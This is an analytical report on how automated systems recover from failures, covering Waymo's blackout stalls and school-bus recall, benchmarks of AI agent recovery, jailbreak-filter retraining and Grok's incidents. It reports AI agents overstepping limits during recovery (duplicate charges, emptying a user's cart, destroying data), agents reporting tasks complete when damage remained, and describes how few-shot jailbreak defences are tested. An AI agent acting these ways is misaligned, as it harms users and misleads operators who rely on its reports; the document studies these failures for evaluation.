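At a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the following figures for the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

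- 829 of its vehicles operated there for at least part of the time.
- They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help.
- In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases.
- Emergency personnel moved two cars by hand, as far as Waymo knew.

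The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, adopted its current reporting rules in November 2024, according to its letter to Waymo (CPUC, 2025). Waymo objects that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case. The objection is fair, so 1,593 overstates the number of cars stranded at dark signals. But the regulator had also asked how long the stoppages lasted, and the filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. Emergency personnel moved two cars, but others may also have delayed them.

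According to the filing, requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that the company responded only after the city told it about the problems. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes him as asking for a direct line of communication during such events. The suspension didn't clear the streets at once, because cars still had to park or drive back to a depot.

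Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power. Both should help in the next power cut, but other events can also immobilise many cars. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours. The flooded streets in November also immobilised many cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should respond to the power cut by requiring some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

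### Measuring the fallback

The usual safety measure for driverless cars is crashes per million miles, which Waymo compares with human benchmarks. The company cites data in which its cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) presents this alongside a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These findings can both be true because a crash rate mostly measures resistance. The Cruise collision would count as one crash whether the car had stayed still or dragged the pedestrian. A car that blocks a fire engine for half an hour doesn't raise the rate unless there is a collision.

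Other figures would describe the fallback more directly:

- the share of fallbacks that end with the car in a suitable place, by the type of event that triggered them
- injuries or damage that occur after the fallback begins
- the full distribution of time that cars spend stopped in traffic, and the largest number stopped at once
- the wait for remote help at the busiest times
- the delay to emergency vehicles

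Ordinary driving produces little evidence about the rarest of these. If a fleet has one serious collision per million miles, and its cars respond harmfully after one collision in 100, a harmful response occurs about once in 100 million miles. Simulated or staged collisions produce evidence much faster. By the 3/n rule, 300 of them without a harmful response would support a claim that the cars respond harmfully after less than 1% of collisions like those in the test.

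Someone still has to choose which collisions to simulate. After the accident, Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations of comparable cases. It could have run such simulations before the accident if anyone had listed a pedestrian under the car as a case to test. Koopman quotes staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The equivalent test for a fleet is a drill in which the usual number of remote staff have to answer simultaneous help requests from hundreds of simulated cars.

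## Whether AI agents can repair their own damage

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to update a customer record, and the surrounding software carries it out. The model then reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents can change databases, send e-mails and charge credit cards without a person approving each step. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes could recover in seconds, whereas OpenAI's staff needed about a day to roll back the flattering GPT-4o update. In tests published in 2026, agents rarely noticed and repaired their mistakes, and some made the damage worse.

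### Which actions an agent can undo

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It can be compensated for if a later action can roughly make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the repair must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a saved copy usually meets all three conditions. A public message fails the third even if the agent deletes it, because people who read it still know its contents.

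Restoring a saved file, like restoring a database backup, can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi's procedure avoided this by merging the versions. It undid the agent's edit and kept someone else's later edit if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

Compensation often leaves some loss. Microsoft's *compensating transaction*, a design guide for programmers, gives the example of a cancelled flight, for which the customer may not get a full refund. Compensation can also fail partway, and sometimes only a person can finish the repair.

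Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the highest class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were higher for 67. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool. Still, it suggests that irreversible actions are a fairly normal part of an agent's work.

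### A payment with no confirmation

Suppose an agent charges a customer $50 to renew a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout error, which it would also get if the request had never reached the service. It may charge the customer twice if it retries, but the customer may lose the subscription if it gives up.

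Programmers have long prevented duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. This works only if the service remembers each key and, when a second request arrives with the same key, returns the first result without taking the money again.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how agents handle lost confirmations in 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing subscriptions, wiring money and paging an engineer. They ran each task in pairs with the same random seed. One run went normally, while in the other the service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. The normal run lets a tester distinguish an agent that recovers badly from one that can't do the task even when the confirmation arrives.

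Let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run of pair i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the faulted run. Conditional recovery success is then

P(success with the fault | success without it) = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

The evaluation used 2,880 pairs of runs, one normal and one faulted, divided equally among three recovery methods. A faulted run counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal with no duplicated or missing effects. The normal run succeeded in 2,406 pairs (83.54%). The faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those pairs, a conditional recovery success rate of 46.72%.

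| Method | Conditional recovery success | Trials with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retries with idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retries with a local log of past actions | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Keys helped so little because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that checks them. On those three, agents with keys recovered every time, and the recovery rate for subscription renewals rose from 40% to 100%. Three other tasks had some built-in protection, such as a database rule that blocked a repeated change. On five of the remaining six, plain retries duplicated the effect in all 400 trials. The overall figure of 46.72% therefore depends heavily on which services the tasks used. With so few tasks, the overall gain from keys was not statistically significant.

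Sah and colleagues did their main runs with two small, older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, then repeated them with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Normal success was 79.20%, but conditional recovery success was only 21.48% with plain retries and 33.20% with keys. When they made all 12 services check keys, conditional recovery success rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates.

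In the main study, faulted runs averaged 0.86 more tool calls than normal runs but only 0.28 more calls to the model, so the retries seem to have come largely from the software around the model. If so, the benchmark measures a retry rule at least as much as the model's judgement. The results therefore don't show that newer models recover worse than small old ones.

Recovery also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. With the commercial models, plain retries had a conditional recovery success of 78.44% when the fault came before the service had changed anything, since there was nothing to duplicate. When the fault interrupted a change halfway, neither plain retries nor keys led to recovery on any of the four tasks tested. An agent that first checked what had happened recovered on one of the four. On another, it could see the half-finished work but had no permitted way to clean it up.

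Despite the benchmark's name, none of these methods reverses a completed action. Sah and colleagues left compensation out of the comparison because the agents had no prepared inverse actions. Their figures measure whether an agent avoids adding a second failure to the first, a useful but much narrower skill than undoing damage.

### When checking first is enough

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine recent models a way to check whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. When told to do everything exactly once, the six strongest nearly always did so, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost confirmation. Software that retried automatically before the model saw the error reduced the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, across four of the models and a range of faults. Many of the duplicates in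 UndoBench would therefore probably disappear if a strong model decided whether to retry and could see the result of its earlier request.

Checking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. In that situation, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this when the delay has no known limit. The request may be lost for good, or it may arrive after the agent has stopped waiting, and the agent can't tell which until it arrives. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost has to send a second one. It will then also send a second one when the first is only delayed, and both will take effect.

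Waiting longer makes duplicate actions less common but doesn't eliminate them. With simulated delays of up to two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking still duplicated the action in 16% of episodes. When every service accepted keys, the duplication rate was 8%, and the average episode took about a minute. Across all faults in a broader set of tests, keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

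In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a customer would probably discover the second charge before the operator did. An unreliable way of checking can lead to more duplicates than having none. When models had no way to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator and duplicated about 13% of actions, compared with around 30% when they could look up the result but had no key.

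These habits also depend on small details of wording. Without the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve. In *RetryBench* (2026), a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often when "retry" was the first option on the list. An operator who measures recovery with one set of tool descriptions should probably measure it again after changing them.

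### Failures that nobody injected

In both sets of experiments, researchers chose the fault. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) instead examined failures that agents had caused themselves, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of shopping, mail, payment and other apps. Agents in AppWorld write blocks of code that can each make several changes. If a block adds an item to a cart, saves an address and then crashes, both changes remain. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and often makes the same changes again.

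Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 of 1,917 such episodes and replayed them, comparing the database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that the block had partly executed in 145 episodes, and could determine the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent went on to do something harmful that the task did not allow. The sample contained as many episodes from newer models as from older ones, although older models had produced most of the failures. After correcting for this, they estimated that 24.6% of recoveries were harmful (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

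Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect, 4 destroyed existing data and 6 made a new, incorrect change. One model, for example, emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. In all 30 cases, the violation was still there at the end.

An operator might try to catch such harm by searching for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raised an alarm if an agent's next block repeated a type of call that had already succeeded. The rule found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because an agent can also do harm without repeating a call, such as by emptying a cart or ordering the wrong product on the first try.

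They also let a small model choose its own idempotency keys in a 17-episode pilot. This didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave a repeated operation a new key. The stronger models in Li's tests almost never did this. The difference may come from the model's ability, or an old operation may be harder to recognise when a model rewrites a whole block of code than when it resends a single request.

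The 24.6% figure is a poor estimate for today's agents. Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes came from models released in 2026, and 136 of the 145 confirmed cases involved the shopping app. Some of the wrong changes might also have happened without a crash. But whatever the exact rate, the finding that an agent's attempt to recover can itself do harm still holds.

### Telling an agent about its mistake

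Perhaps agents fail to repair errors only because they don't notice them. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this by collecting 129 errors, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, from agents' own attempts at tasks. They restored the exact state after each error and let 12 models continue from there. The models got either no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or a description of the error with repair guidance.

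To recover completely, an agent had to correct the error, leave other data intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, did this in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. All models averaged 2% without help and 5% with a plan. Telling the agents that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference for most models. Better detection would therefore not be enough to make these agents repair their mistakes.

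Before testing the models, the researchers demonstrated a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix and left the rest as unknown. In the two sets of tasks that all 12 models attempted, the best model, when it had a plan, completely recovered from 54% of the errors known to be fixable. The researchers did not test any Claude or Gemini models, so the best current agents may do better.

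Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 runs step by step to find when repair stopped being possible. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was when the error occurred, so even an immediate response would have been too late. Another 14 errors were still repairable at the end of the run.

A developer who reports only completed tasks may count runs as successes even though the agent left damage unrepaired. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the usual test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

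### Recovery that people prefer

An agent can often repair damage in several ways, and people may disagree about which is best. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 human comparisons between written recovery plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough or long-term ones. For 130 pairs of plans, two people made the same comparison. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, they agreed on about 57.5% of the pairs.

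The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Each task starts after an agent has done harm, such as posting a file with sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm. In that example, it deletes the message, checks who has access to the file and sends the file to the correct channel. This is not a full restoration by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because someone may already have read the file.

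They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with two versions of the same model that drew up ten plans and picked one. One version picked with the help of written criteria, and the other used a small model trained on the human comparisons. Human judges then chose between pairs of complete runs, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The version with written criteria gained 75 points over the unaided model and the one with the trained model gained 120. A lead of d points means that judges should prefer the higher-rated version with probability

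1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is about 61% for 75 points and 67% for 120. These gains are real but moderate, and they are relative. An agent that left most of the harm in place could still gain 120 points over one that left slightly more.

BackBench also assumes that someone or something has already detected the harm, a choice Li, CH-Wang and colleagues made to study recovery on its own. It therefore starts after D has ended and can't show how much harm an agent would do before anyone noticed. The preference for quick fixes also calls for caution, because a plan that stops the immediate harm may leave its cause in place.

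### Learning to recover during a task

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and recovery in a program that runs alongside an agent. At each step, the program checks for an invalid action, a lack of progress or reasoning that doesn't match what the agent has observed. If it finds an invalid action, it requests a corrected one. For the other two problems, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries to guide the agent's next step. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

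Sentry classified 81.7% of 939 detected failures as resolved. That figure somewhat overstates its success, because it leaves out undetected failures and includes some that the agent would have overcome alone. In a better test, the researchers took 200 points at which Sentry had offered guidance for one of the two harder kinds of failure, and ran the agent from each point once with the guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without. Its final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs of runs, equal in 101 and worse in 25.

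Unnecessary interventions can make an agent perform worse, much as false alarms waste the time of staff who have to read them. On a shopping benchmark, the average score fell from 0.364 to 0.296 when the agent could see every lesson all the time. Intervening without first checking for a failure reduced it to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no help.

Human annotators recruited by Ji and colleagues agreed with Sentry's recovery judgements in about 82% of cases. But "recovery" here means that the agent stopped looping or reasoning badly and returned to its task. An agent could meet that standard without refunding a duplicate payment it had made earlier. The main experiments also used a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, although the gains persisted with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

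### Listed and novel failures

These tests differ most in who chose the failure.

| Test | Source of the failure | What the agent learns about it | Known or novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | One injected fault per run | An error message | Known |
| Li | Twelve types of injected fault or none | An error message, or nothing | Known |
| Li, CH-Wang and colleagues | Harmful states that the designers set up | That it has to repair harm | Known |
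| Ji and colleagues | The agent's own failures, in set categories | A diagnosis and related lessons | New cases of known kinds |
| Dokme and colleagues | Agents' own errors | Anything from nothing to a repair plan | Mostly new cases of known kinds |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Agents' own coding errors | An error message | Mostly new cases of known kinds |

A failure that nobody planned can still be of a familiar kind. Code that crashes halfway, for example, is among the most familiar problems in programming. None of these tests therefore clearly measures recovery from a kind of failure that the developer had neither tested nor planned for.

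Some of the methods are better suited to novel failures than others. Trofimov and Novikov judged harm by comparing the final database with the user's request, so they could recognise an emptied cart as harm without having listed it in advance. A count of duplicated calls would have missed it. Dokme and colleagues also searched for errors by their effects, but they would have missed an error that changed no stored data, such as wrong advice to a user.

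Sentry would be a good candidate for a stricter test. Ji and colleagues checked that its lessons helped on new tasks, but those tasks could involve the same kinds of failure as the old ones. A stricter test would remove every lesson about one kind of failure, such as repeated actions, and check whether the remaining lessons help an agent stuck in a loop. Each withheld kind of failure would count as a single trial, as with withheld classes of attack, and Sentry has only three broad categories of failure.

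## Whether fixes hold when the failure returns

Once the chatbot company understands the trick that exposed its customers' addresses, it can add the trick to its tests, and the novel failure becomes a known failure mode. If the company then changes the chatbot so that the trick no longer works, it has used what it learned from the recovery to make the chatbot more resistant. This last step often goes wrong. A company can know exactly how a failure happened and still release a fix that stops only the version it saw, or that a later update undoes.

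### Four measures of a fix

- Time to a lasting fix runs from detection until the release of a fix after which the failure does not return during a stated watch period.
- Success on unseen variants is the proportion by which the fix lowers the failure rate on versions of the failure that the engineers did not have when they built it.
- Damage elsewhere is whatever the fix makes worse, such as the over-refusal rate.
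- Recurrence rate is the number of times the failure returns after the declared fix, per mile, conversation or other unit of use.

The time to restore service can be short even when the time to a lasting fix is long, because a company can resume normal service with a patch that fails a week later.

The watch period has to be long enough to mean something. Suppose a failure occurred r times a week before the fix, at random, and the fix removed exactly 90% of it. The chance of seeing no failures in w weeks is then e^(−0.1rw). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

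w ≈ 30 / r

If a failure used to occur twice a week, engineers need 15 weeks without it to support a claim that their fix removed at least 90% of occurrences. If it occurred once a month, they need 30 months. For rare failures, the claim that a fix works therefore depends mostly on whether the engineers have understood the cause.

The recurrence rate also depends on what counts as the same failure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has a category called "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes as events with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident. By that definition, a failure that causes the same harm for a different reason might not count as a return. An operator can avoid the problem by reporting one rate for failures with the same cause and another for failures with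 the same harm.

### Retraining a filter after one example

The best-known experiment on learning from attacks is *Rapid Response* (2024). Peng, Michael and colleagues noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and asked how well a developer could adapt after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks.

They used six types of jailbreak against three models of the time, each behind a filter that screened users' inputs. In their most effective method, they took one successful example of each type and had another language model make 1,000 attempts to imitate it with different harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on the imitations and on harmless queries, and tested it on attacks it had not seen.

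| Test attacks | Reduction in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| New attacks of the same six types | 99.6% |
| Altered versions of the same six types | 93.6% |

The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the retrained filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another method, in which a model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well on the original attack types after one example but did much worse on altered versions.

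Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the filter's harmless training queries came from the same collection as the test queries.

The altered versions are unseen variants of six attack types, and the filter had trained on an example of each type. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on five of the types would help against the sixth. Six is also a small number of trials. Even if the method had worked on all six, its chance of failing on the next type could still be as high as 39%, by the formula for withheld attack families.

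The experiment also does not measure how long it takes to find an attack, retrain the filter and release it. "Rapid" refers to the number of examples the filter needs. The design assumes that the developer can recognise successful attacks afterwards by checking answers that have already gone to users. In a real attack, harm would accumulate until the retrained filter was released. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the approach better suited to failures that each do little harm, and warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

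A 93.6% reduction may also be too little against a persistent attacker. An altered attack that originally worked half the time would now work 3.2% of the time, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator would also have to notice the attempts and block the attacker.

OpenAI's quick repair of the early GPT-6.2 variant that SecureBio tested is a more recent example of the same practice. A tester would need a set of requests that OpenAI's engineers had never seen to show that the repair would also stop new versions of SecureBio's requests.

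### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo gives its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

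| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | A software release dated 20 August reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the fault and write a correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
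| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate |

According to the filing, Waymo's software had long included features that keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software judged that they were blocking the bus. Waymo had passed 100 million miles of driverless operation in July, before the new release, so those miles did not test it. The problem may have begun before August. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it considered earlier incidents of the same kind likely.

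Waymo finished installing the correction 56 days after the first known event. By then, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer complained that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software, because the rollout began on 5 November. Waymo offered the reassurance too early, but these cases alone don't show that the correction failed.

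Violations after 17 November are stronger evidence. A district spokesperson quoted in Education Week (2026) said violations continued after the December recall. In the January case, though, the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

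The risk to a child crossing the road was the same as in September, but this time the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. Waymo's correction could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the incident.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation never covered all the cases, because many videos show cars that didn't visibly stop or slow down. If so, the cars had more than one fault, and fixing one would leave the others. Koopman also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes. But Waymo named the November update as the remedy in its recall filing, so these appear to be one fix reported twice.

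#### How much the correction helped

An Austin school police official put the number of Waymo violations there at 24 by January. This implies 14 up to 5 November and about 10 in the next ten weeks, which included the winter holidays. With counts this small, the rate could have halved or stayed the same.

NHTSA's latest inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. This suggests that the correction was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the 9 weeks before the correction and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after, yet the weekly rate would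 have fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The recall filing lists 12 citations in the 50 days to 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, by the watch-period formula, about 18 weeks without a citation would support a reduction of at least 90%, and schools had probably been open for about 20 weeks since March. If police and bus cameras caught violations as reliably as before, Waymo's statement is fairly good evidence that violations had become much rarer by then. Even so, the time to a lasting fix was at least five months, not 56 days.

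Waymo's conduct in the meantime matters as much as the quality of the correction. Austin's schools asked the company to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Waymo declined. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure measures resistance across all driving and gives little information about a fault that appeared in September. Waymo did restrict freeway driving while it worked on a remedy in a 2026 recall over construction zones, according to NHTSA. Such a restriction contains the harm even if the first correction fails.

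Koopman compares Waymo with human drivers. According to the Austin official, about 98% of them did not get a second ticket in the semester. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because its roughly 200 cars in the city effectively share one driver, which has many more chances to reoffend than a person does. It would be fairer to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus. But shared software should make it easier to correct every car at once, so a failure that keeps returning across the fleet is a bad sign.

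### Grok's successive failures

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Its failures in 2025 and early 2026 show how much the number of recurrences depends on whether one compares the failures' causes or their harms.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. The May failure was a recurrence because the cause was much the same, even though the harm was different. The company then promised to review changes to the instructions, publish them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

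In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI attributed this to a software update that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. This was a recurrence if the earlier failure is described as a change to the instructions reaching the public without adequate testing, but not if it is described as an employee bypassing review. The broader description is more useful for prevention because it also covers updates the company itself approved. Since the old instructions stayed active for about 16 hours, the promised monitoring does not seem to have led to a quick shutdown.

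Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. This involved a different feature and a different harm from the earlier text failures, so it was not a recurrence of them. But it was hardly a new kind of failure, since people had misused image generators this way for years.

### An argument that safety survives every update

Waymo's August release and xAI's July update both introduced failures into systems that were already in use. Sun and colleagues propose a framework, R²AI, that is meant to keep a system safe through a long series of updates. It has four components:

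- A fast safe model screens inputs and outputs, and developers can retrain it quickly when a new threat appears.
- A slow safe model produces the answers and reasons about difficult or unfamiliar cases.
- A "safety wind tunnel" contains an automated attacker and a verifier that judges whether the system has failed.
- The external environment is the world of real users, whose reports and attacks supply material for further training.

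The fast model would do roughly what the retrained filter does in Peng and colleagues' experiment, while the slow model would learn more general lessons from the same failures.

If the system crosses a serious limit, a reset-and-recover step halts it. Developers then redefine what counts as safe, use trusted earlier versions to diagnose the failure, and build a new, verifiable version. This goes further than a rollback because it requires new safety conditions as well as an old model. But the earlier versions passed their checks under earlier conditions, and they may share the weakness that caused the failure. The step also begins only after someone has detected the problem.

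The case for long-term safety is a proof by induction. Let A(t) be the system after update t, and let M be the set of systems that meet the safety conditions.

1. Some initial system A(t₀) is in M.
2. If A(t) is in M, the update process produces an A(t+1) that is also in M.
3. Therefore A(t) is in M for every t from t₀ onwards.

The proof is valid, but the second premise assumes most of what is in dispute. Developers already try to make each update preserve safety, but they sometimes fail without noticing. Sun and colleagues present the premise as a hypothesis. They describe adversarial training and feedback as ways to satisfy it, but don't show that these are sufficient.

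Even a small risk that each update makes a system unsafe adds up quickly. If each update independently has a 99% chance of preserving safety, a system updated weekly has a 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35%, chance of staying safe for two years. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per update is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 consecutive updates with no loss of safety, by the 3/n rule. At one update a week, that would take almost six years, and the early updates might be weak evidence about later updates to a much more capable model.

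The induction also holds M fixed, but new attacks or new uses can make M a poor description of safety while the system remains in it. The reset step allows for this by redefining M. The proof then starts again with a new first premise, which someone has to establish for the new conditions, and it does not cover harm done before the reset. Sun and colleagues expect systems to meet events that exceed their safeguards, so reset-and-recover may be the more important part of the framework.

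The paper does not measure recovery. It is a position paper whose main text reports no experiment with R²AI, and it gives no time to detect, time to restore or recurrence rate. It proposes using the wind tunnel to evaluate resilience but doesn't specify a score. Its five levels of safety count the ability to halt unsafe behaviour as resistance, although a halt normally contains a failure that has already begun. *Position*, the 2026 version by Sun, Wang and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the framework's main components.

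One proposed use of the wind tunnel, checking that old vulnerabilities stay closed as the system changes, would produce useful evidence. After each update, a developer could rerun every past failure, along with variants withheld from training, and publish the share that recurred. This would measure recurrence directly and test the second premise, at least for known failures.

### Systems that improve under stress

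Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should be "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve when exposed to shocks. They define resilience narrowly, as a return to the earlier state. Woods and many others also include adapting after a failure, and under that definition antifragility is mostly an ambitious form of adaptation.

Their formal argument concerns the gap between the best possible plan and the plan a developer or AI system chooses with a mistaken picture of the world:

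Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π†)

V is a plan's value in the real world, π* is the best plan, and π† is the plan that looks best under the mistaken picture at time t. Suppose π† looks worth 100 but is really worth 60, because the picture leaves out a rare disaster, while π* looks worth 95 and is really worth 90. The gap in real value is 30. More practice within the same mistaken picture won't reduce this gap, which shrinks only if the developer learns to give the rare disaster its proper weight.

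Jin and Lee prove that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the environment that leads to a disastrous choice. This is weaker than their conclusion that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, because it doesn't show that a particular developer holds such a picture. The practical worry is still reasonable, since Waymo's engineers evidently did not foresee what their new prediction method would do near a school bus.

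Alongside ordinary safeguards, they recommend deliberate stress tests in simulations or small trials, where failures are recoverable, and continuous monitoring for new attacks after release. This answers the objection that nobody should expose the public to shocks so that a system can learn from them.

To show that a system is antifragile, a developer would have to demonstrate that experience with some failures reduces harm from different ones. Better performance on repeated failures isn't enough, because an ordinary patch can achieve that. Researchers could run a first test by repeating the rapid response experiment with one of the six types of attack left out of the retraining, then checking whether that attack still became less effective.

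## Safety-II and the capacity to cope with surprise

A company can fix every failure it has had, retest for each one after every update, and still cope badly with a new kind of failure. Measures of detection, containment and repair all start from a real or staged failure. Hollnagel argues that organisations should also study ordinary days, because much of what keeps a system safe happens when nothing goes wrong.

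### Studying what goes right

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) uses "Safety-I" for the view that a hospital is safe if few things go wrong there. Managers who hold this view look for the causes of each failure and remove them or put up barriers. They assume that they can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each part either works or fails.

If one procedure in 10,000 goes wrong, people following Safety-I give nearly all their attention to that one. Hollnagel and his co-authors also ask why the other 9,999 went right, and they conclude that staff constantly adjust how they work. Written procedures describe "work-as-imagined", the job as managers picture it. "Work-as-done" differs because time is short, information is missing and patients have several illnesses at once. A doctor who applied all fifty pages of a guideline to every patient with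 a headache would have almost no time left for treatment. Doctors therefore take shortcuts, which nearly always work but occasionally combine to produce a bad outcome. On this view, the same adjustments lead to both success and failure, so a rule that prevents them can make patients less safe.

Safety-II is the ability to make things go right under varying conditions. To improve it, Hollnagel and colleagues recommend watching everyday work and choosing which events to study by how often they occur rather than how severe they are.

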